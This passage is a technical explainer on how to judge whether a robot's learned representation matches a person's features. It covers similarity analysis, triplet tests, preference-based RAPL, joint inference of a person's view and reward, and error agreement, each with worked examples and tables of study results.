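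Calibration solves only part of the problem because it can only reshape features that have already been specified. The researchers chose the two features that participants taught, so the study couldn't reveal a third that participants might have cared about more.

### Comparing representations instead of certifying one

One reply to these objections is that feature prediction error was meant for comparing representations, so it doesn't have to prove that any of them is a match. Bobu, Liu and colleagues write that the representations from *SIRL* are not perfectly aligned with the features that matter, "just *better* aligned" than the alternatives.

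Their experiment supports this claim better than a single low score would, because it used the same kind of probe on representations that were all the same size.

But a comparison can still go wrong if its faults favour one representation. Suppose one representation contains only the exact stove distance, and another contains the heat of the stove and a slightly noisy distance, with a noise variance of 0.005. If the listed feature is stove distance, the first has an error of 0 and the second about 0.005. If the target is closeness to a hot stove, the first has an error of 0.083 and the second about 0.022, so leaving heat off the list reverses the ranking.

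*SIRL* has a related advantage because its similarity queries train the network on almost exactly what the test measures. It might no longer outperform the autoencoder on a feature the simulated person never used.

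## How can a match be judged when the person's features are unknown?

Feature prediction error requires the true value of every feature, and nobody can supply those for a real person. But people can answer simpler questions, such as how similar two situations are or which one they prefer. Researchers can then check whether a representation fits the answers.

### Comparing two sets of distances

In *representational similarity analysis*, researchers ask people how different they find each pair of items, then check whether the pairs rated most different are also the farthest apart in the representation.

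Suppose someone who cares only about laptop distance looks at four pictures of the mug. In pictures A, B, C and D, the mug is 10, 20, 70 and 90 cm from the laptop, and B and D show a brighter room. The person rates the difference between each pair from 0 to 100. One representation contains only the square of the laptop distance in metres. The other contains the laptop distance in metres and the room's brightness, which is 0 for A and C and 1 for B and D. The table gives the distance between each pair, with its rank in brackets:

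| Pair | Person's rating | Squared laptop distance | Laptop distance and brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 (1) | 0.03 (1) | 1.00 (3) |
| A and C | 60 (4) | 0.48 (4) | 0.60 (1) |
| A and D | 80 (6) | 0.80 (6) | 1.28 (6) |
| B and C | 50 (3) | 0.45 (3) | 1.12 (5) |
| B and D | 70 (5) | 0.77 (5) | 0.70 (2) |
| C and D | 20 (2) | 0.32 (2) | 1.02 (4) |

If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs, the rank correlation is

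ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The first representation ranks the pairs exactly as the person does, so its score is 1. For the second, the squared differences add up to 30, so its score is 1 − 180/210 = 0.14.

A linear probe would do better on the second representation, because the probe can ignore brightness but can't take square roots. The rank correlation therefore detects surplus information that feature prediction error misses. However, the correlation depends on scale. If brightness ran from 0 to 0.01 instead of 0 to 1, the second representation would also score 1, despite containing the same information.

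*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) uses this measure to compare image models with people and monkeys, and notes that the measure requires no fitting to the biological data. The study estimates uncertainty by resampling items rather than pairs. This matters because pairs aren't independent. With 50 items there are 1,225 pairs, and one unusual item affects 49 of them.

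### Choosing the odd one out

People use rating scales differently, so many studies have them pick the odd one out of three items, much as *SIRL* does. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) does this with photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. *Triplet accuracy* is the share of triplets in which the two items closest together in the representation are the two the person didn't pick, and guessing scores 33%.

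The four mug pictures form four triplets. The representation with squared laptop distance gets all of them right. The one with brightness gets none right, because it always pairs the two pictures with the same lighting.

Even a perfect representation would score far below 100% at predicting people's answers, because people disagree. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) used data from 30 people who judged the same 1,000 triplets. The majority choice of the other 29 matched a person's answer only 67.8% of the time. A triplet accuracy of 60% is therefore more than three-quarters of the way from guessing to that ceiling.

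Before scoring a representation, researchers often fit a linear map that can stretch some of its dimensions and shrink others. Avitan and Golan tested whether the score still identifies the right representation after this fitting. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements and used each model in turn to generate artificial answers that were as inconsistent as people's. They then refitted all 20 models to these answers. The model that had generated the answers scored best in fewer than 80% of simulations, even with 4.2 million training triplets, and in fewer than 50% with 100,000 triplets.

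Less flexible fitting made the models easier to tell apart but lowered their accuracy on human answers. The exact percentages depend on the choice of models, but a similar problem could affect feature prediction error because it also relies on a fitted linear map.

The question can also be ambiguous. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) tested language models on triplets of words and noted that the task doesn't specify which kind of similarity to use. "Cat" is close to "rat" in spelling and to "meow" in association. Models often chose the same word as most people, but the distances in their representations poorly predicted how much people disagreed.

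*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts an older objection to treating similarity as a distance. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that people's similarity judgements depend on the context and on the direction of the comparison, whereas the distance from A to B always equals the distance from B to A. Nosofsky (1986) later showed that distances can fit human judgements very well if the weight of each dimension varies with the context. Someone might find two paths past a laptop very different when the mug is full and almost identical when it's empty, so experimenters should ask about similarity in the context where the robot will work.

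### Do human-like similarities make values easier to learn?

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a higher similarity score has practical benefits. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were, and another 200 scored the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten values, such as morality, honesty or fairness. The researchers also obtained similarity matrices for the same actions from 20 language models.

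A simple learning program then used one model's matrix at a time. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of 10 actions drawn from a set of 25 and received that action's average human score plus noise. It predicted the scores of other actions from their similarity to those it had tried, so a low score for stealing a quarter also lowered its predictions for similar actions. Afterwards, it chose among the other 25 actions without further feedback.

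The table shows how the models' similarity to people correlated with the program's results for five of the ten values. A "bad" action is one that people scored below 50.

| Value | Average score while learning | Average score on new actions | Bad choices among new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
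| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

More human-like similarities were associated with better choices among new actions for every value except difficulty. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty is an exception because it depends on each person's abilities.

The evidence that learning also became safer is weaker. For four values, including morality, programs with more human-like similarities took slightly more bad actions while learning. Wynn and colleagues report that the extra bad actions scored just below 50, and that severely bad ones became much rarer.

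These correlations come from only 20 representations. None was very human-like, with rank correlations with people's similarity ratings ranging from 0.06 to 0.40. The models with the most human-like similarities could also have been better for other reasons.

Two further tests make that explanation less likely. In the first, Wynn and colleagues gradually moved each model's matrix towards the human one, and results improved for every model. In the second, they built a matrix based only on the length of each description. When the program was learning morality, it averaged 80.0 with the human matrix and 44.1 with the length matrix. When the goal was to choose long descriptions, it averaged 70.2 with the human matrix and 80.4 with the length matrix, so human-like similarities helped with human values in particular.

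The link was much weaker when nine language models chose the actions themselves. Similarity to people had a correlation of 0.10 with the average morality score and −0.16 with the number of immoral actions. These models rarely chose immoral actions, which left little room for improvement.

No later study seems to have repeated the whole test, but Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined a related question in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained language models to follow one value at a time and measured how the models' behaviour changed on other values. How far training on one value carried over to another had a correlation of 0.45 with the similarity between the two values in a model's internal activations, but only 0.05 with the similarity between their written descriptions.

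This supports the idea that learning spreads between things a model represents as similar. But Liu and colleagues didn't check whether those similarities were human-like. Their result also suggests that similarities between descriptions may not predict how a neural network learns. Wynn and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the similarities directly to their learning program.

Results from computer vision are mixed. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) found that training image models to judge similarity more like humans do improved their accuracy on many tasks and made them more robust to unfamiliar data. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that such training helps models find related images but may make them worse at classifying images.

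### Using preferences to shape the distances

People also notice things that don't matter to them. Someone might judge two videos similar because both show a red mug, even if they don't care about the mug's colour. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore ask people which videos they prefer instead of which look alike. Their method, RAPL, uses the answers to adjust a pretrained image network.

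The person ranks three videos of the robot. RAPL treats the second-best video, j, as more similar to the best one, i, than the worst one, k, is. Training adjusts the representation to make this ranking probable under the formula

P(j is closer to i than k is) = e^(−d(i, j)) / (e^(−d(i, j)) + e^(−d(i, k)))

where d is the distance between two videos. If the distances are 1 and 3, the probability is 88%.

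RAPL calculates d by matching the frames of one video with those of the other so that the total difference between the matched frames' representations is as small as possible, a technique called *optimal transport*. The matching ignores the order of the frames, so the distance between a video and the same video played backwards is zero unless the direction is visible in the individual frames. Once the representation is trained, the robot's reward at each moment depends on how closely its camera image matches the frames of a video the person liked.

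In one simulation, a robot arm had to push objects together. When trained with a reward learned from 150 rankings, it succeeded about 70% of the time, similar to when it was trained with the true reward. With 25 rankings, it succeeded about 45% of the time. Ordinary reward learning, which predicts a reward directly from images, led to a success rate of no more than about 10% with the same 150 rankings.

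Tian and colleagues then used RAPL to fine-tune policies on a real arm. The user wanted it to pick up a cup by the handle, place a fork gently in a bowl, and hold a bag of crisps by the edges. RAPL learned from 20 human rankings per task and used its reward to produce 200 artificial rankings for fine-tuning. The table shows the share of 15 test set-ups in which the user approved of the robot's behaviour:

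| Fine-tuning method | Cup | Fork | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 human rankings used directly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL with 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary reward learning with 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary reward learning with 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

RAPL and the 100 human rankings both averaged 0.67, which is the basis for the claim that RAPL needs a fifth as much human feedback. But with only 15 tests per task, differences of 0.1 or 0.2 could easily be due to chance. Tian and colleagues also didn't test whether fewer than 100 rankings would have been enough when used directly, so the true reduction could be smaller.

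*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduced the human input further. It used 5 human preferences for one real-robot task and 10 for another, plus thousands of unlabelled video pairs, and outperformed a method that used only the human preferences.

A method that needs little feedback may still learn a representation that doesn't match the person's features. Like the preference networks in the *SIRL* study, RAPL learns only how much the person likes each video. If someone likes one video because the mug stays far from the laptop and another equally well because the mug stays upright, RAPL's training doesn't require it to represent the two videos differently.

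### Inferring what the person sees along with what they want

Actions can mislead an observer who assumes that the person sees everything in the scene, as they did in the bakery example. The algorithm that Rane and colleagues tested in their grid world therefore infers two things together from a recorded path ζ. One is the reward function R, and the other is the person's simplified view of what is possible, T̃:

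P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

A numerical version of the bakery example shows why this helps. Suppose that when Alice thinks she can reach both places, she chooses her favorite 90% of the time. On two days the bakery can be reached only through the unlocked buildings, and she goes to the fast-food place. On a third day the bakery is on the street, and she goes there.

An observer who assumes that she knows about the buildings calculates that her three choices have a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if she prefers the bakery and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if she prefers fast food. If both preferences seemed equally likely at first, the observer becomes 90% sure that she prefers fast food. Now suppose the observer thinks she is equally likely to know or not know about the buildings. If she doesn't know, her first two choices were inevitable, which adds 0.9 to the bakery's total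 and 0.1 to that of fast food. The probability that she prefers the bakery is then 0.909/1.09, or 83%.

Ignoring the person's view can cause an especially large loss of reward in long tasks. Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on this loss that is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on a reward one step later. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises this factor from 90 to 9,900.

The comparison with human participants covered only four scenarios. In the hardest, where the walker didn't notice the shortcuts to the preferred goal, 70% of participants identified the preference correctly. In the other three, 98% or 99% did. Participants' judgements correlated more strongly with the joint method (0.97) than with standard reward learning (0.76).

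The main difficulty is that the experimenter has to list the details a person might overlook. Rane and colleagues considered only whether the walker noticed the shortcuts, but if a person might overlook any combination of 20 objects, there are more than a million possible views. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) instead estimates how strongly someone tends to ignore certain kinds of object, such as patches of ice.

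### Comparing mistakes

Another option is to check whether people and models make the same mistakes. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, propose *misclassification agreement*, which uses only the items that both got wrong:

Agreement = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is how often both gave the same wrong answer, and p_e is how often they would do so by chance. Suppose a person and a model both misidentify the same 100 pictures. If they give the same wrong answer for 60 and would do so for 30 by chance, the score is 0.43. On image and video tasks, the measure correlated strongly with comparisons of internal representations, which are harder to obtain for people.

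It works only for questions with a correct answer. It could show whether a robot confuses the same objects as a person does, but not whether the robot shares the person's view of how close a mug should come to a laptop.

### How the substitutes compare with the two main scores

| Measure | What the person provides | List of features needed? | Affected by ties between optimal actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
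| Action prediction error | Recorded actions | No | Yes, often strongly |
| Feature prediction error | Nothing, if the features have formulas | Yes, with their true values | No |
| Similarity matrix or triplets | Similarity judgements | No | No |
| RAPL | Rankings of videos | No | Only if tie-breaks follow a habit |
| Joint inference of view and reward | Recorded actions | Yes, of details the person may overlook | Yes |
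| Misclassification agreement | Answers to questions with a correct answer | No | No |

An experimenter could turn RAPL and joint inference into tests of an existing representation, though neither is a score for one as it stands. With RAPL, the experimenter could freeze a representation and measure how often its distances reproduce new rankings. Like test preference accuracy, this requires no recorded actions. With joint inference, the experimenter could first estimate which details the person takes into account, then use a probe to look for them in the representation.

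Ties affect the two methods differently. If someone likes two videos equally and ranks them at random, the conflicting answers cancel out, and RAPL learns to place both at the same distance from a better video. With joint inference, a habit can look like evidence of a belief. Suppose a walker always passes an obstacle on the right, although the left is equally good. Someone who thinks both sides are open would be expected to go right half the time, and someone who thinks the left is blocked would always go right. Five such choices raise the odds of the second explanation over the first by a factor of 32, even if the walker knew the left was open.

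All of these substitutes also depend on which situations the experimenter chooses. If the mug is 50 cm from the laptop in every picture, laptop distance can't affect anyone's similarity judgements, and a representation that omits it can still get a perfect score. Without a list of features, the experimenter can't check that each one varies, so it is safest to sample widely from the homes and tasks where the robot will work.
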